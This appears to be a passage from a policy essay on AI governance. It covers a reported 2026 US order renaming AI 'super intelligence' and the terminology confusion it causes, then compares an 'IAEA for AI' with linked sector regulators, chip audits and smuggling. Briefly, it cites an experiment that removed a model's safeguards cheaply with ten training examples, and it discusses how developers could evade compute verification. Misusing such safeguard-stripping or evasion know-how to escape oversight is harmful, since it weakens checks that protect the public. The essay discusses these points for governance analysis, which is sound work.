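On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times published the full text. The order applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows, but agencies need not change older regulations, contracts or historical documents. Before signing it, Trump polled his social media followers, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

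For now, "super intelligence" means whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, including a simple model that predicts pump failures. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for legislation. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" on 6 December.

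Most specialists use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. A foreign delegate may therefore expect an American paper on "SI safety in nuclear plants" to discuss such an intellect, when the paper actually gives advice on vibration sensors. Engineers also use SI for the International System of Units, so "SI data" in a maintenance report could mean measurements in kilograms and metres. Anyone looking for American documents from after September 2026 should search for both terms.

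Joint texts will be more awkward. In the December 2025 guidance, the nine agencies took their definition of AI from the same US law that Trump's order cites. If they revise the guidance, the three American agencies would have to write "super intelligence" for the same systems that their partners call AI, unless someone grants an exception. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a law-firm analysis, warns of wider problems if federal wording diverges from international standards and companies' compliance programmes. A dispute over the new term could also delay an otherwise uncontested paragraph in an IAEA resolution.

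The damage is limited as long as the definition stays the same, because a translator can replace one term with the other. It would be more serious if Congress adopted a narrower definition that covered only the most advanced systems. American and foreign regulators could then agree on a sentence about "super intelligence" but disagree about whether it covered a particular model.

A simple way to avoid such misunderstandings is to define the terms at the start, as the cyber agencies do in their guidance. There, "safety" always means the physical safety of equipment and people, and "security" means the protection of information and computer systems. The definitions let nuclear specialists, for whom security also includes fences and guards, see the difference early.

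### One agency or many linked bodies

Some experts would address these problems by creating one international agency, often called an "IAEA for AI". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would help countries share the benefits of AI, develop safeguards and monitor whether countries comply with them. It could grow out of the existing network of AI institutes and the AI summits, and later inspect data centres. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a framework centred on the United Nations, and China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The alternative is to keep today's sector bodies and link them through common terms, joint guidance and shared incident reports.

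Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, is mostly in private hands, is hard to detect, and changes quickly. Experts also disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

Belfield bases the case for verification on developers' need for huge data centres and scarce chips to train the most advanced models. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Under one proposal, auditors would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run.

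A rough calculation suggests that such checks could work well against large violations. If a company secretly used 10% of its chips, challenging 50 chips at random would hit at least one of them 99.5% of the time. If it used only 1%, the chance would fall to about 40%, and auditors would need about 300 challenges to raise it to 95%.

Verification gets much harder after training. Gomes notes that people can run small open-weight models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company or inspector can see them. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. The attackers who used ARTEX mostly chose cheap models, so an agency that watched only the largest training runs might have paid little attention to the models that mattered most in the autumn of 2026.

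Gomes would respond by building checks into the chips, though older chips without them would remain in use. Belfield concedes that the case for these institutions weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to get the same results with much less computing power.

Belfield's main enforcement tool is access to chips. Countries without certified regulation of advanced AI could not import the best ones. A chip registry and random audits would make evasion harder. Such measures seem necessary because smugglers already move large quantities. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before US authorities broke it up.

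The political obstacle is larger. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A chip agreement run by the United States and its allies could look just as unfair to China as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union.

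The current US government does not want such an agency. On 23 September 2026, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq. Without the United States, an agency would have no access to most of the data centres it was meant to inspect. A Chinese embassy spokesperson responded to the hacking allegations by calling for more cooperation and new international rules.

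Sector bodies can already rely on sanctions. Port officials can detain a ship, and a nuclear regulator can refuse to let a plant install an AI product. But these sanctions fall on the user, and no nuclear regulator can force a developer in another country to correct its model. Sector bodies would have more influence if they acted together. A developer might ignore one plant's demand for information about faults, but it would probably take the demand more seriously if energy, health and banking regulators all made it a condition of use.

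A new agency would also be slow. Belfield expects the proposed institutions to take "years or decades", although governments could begin with small steps. Existing bodies can sometimes act much faster. The FSB, for example, finalized its draft advice on AI in four months, but linking the FSB to the IAEA would not speed up the IAEA's guidance.

Supporters of an agency can reply that a crisis may change what governments will accept. According to another study in Hatz's review, politicians between 1944 and 1951 seriously discussed nuclear proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. Most of those proposals failed, but a serious AI accident could create a similar opportunity. Governments would be better prepared for it if they already had a detailed plan.

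Neither design would automatically deal with the decimal comma fault. Inspectors looking for secret training runs would find nothing wrong, because the developer hid nothing. Linked sector bodies could pass on the pharmacist's report, but they might not know that the plant used the same model. The developer knew its vendors, and the vendors knew their customers, so the simplest remedy would be to require them to send fault notices down that chain, with a copy to a small office that informs regulators in every sector. The seven governments behind the December 2025 guidance could set up the office without a treaty, though each would need its own law or contract terms to make the notices compulsory. This system would not help against a developer that conceals a fault or trains a dangerous model in secret. The argument for international inspectors is much stronger in those cases.
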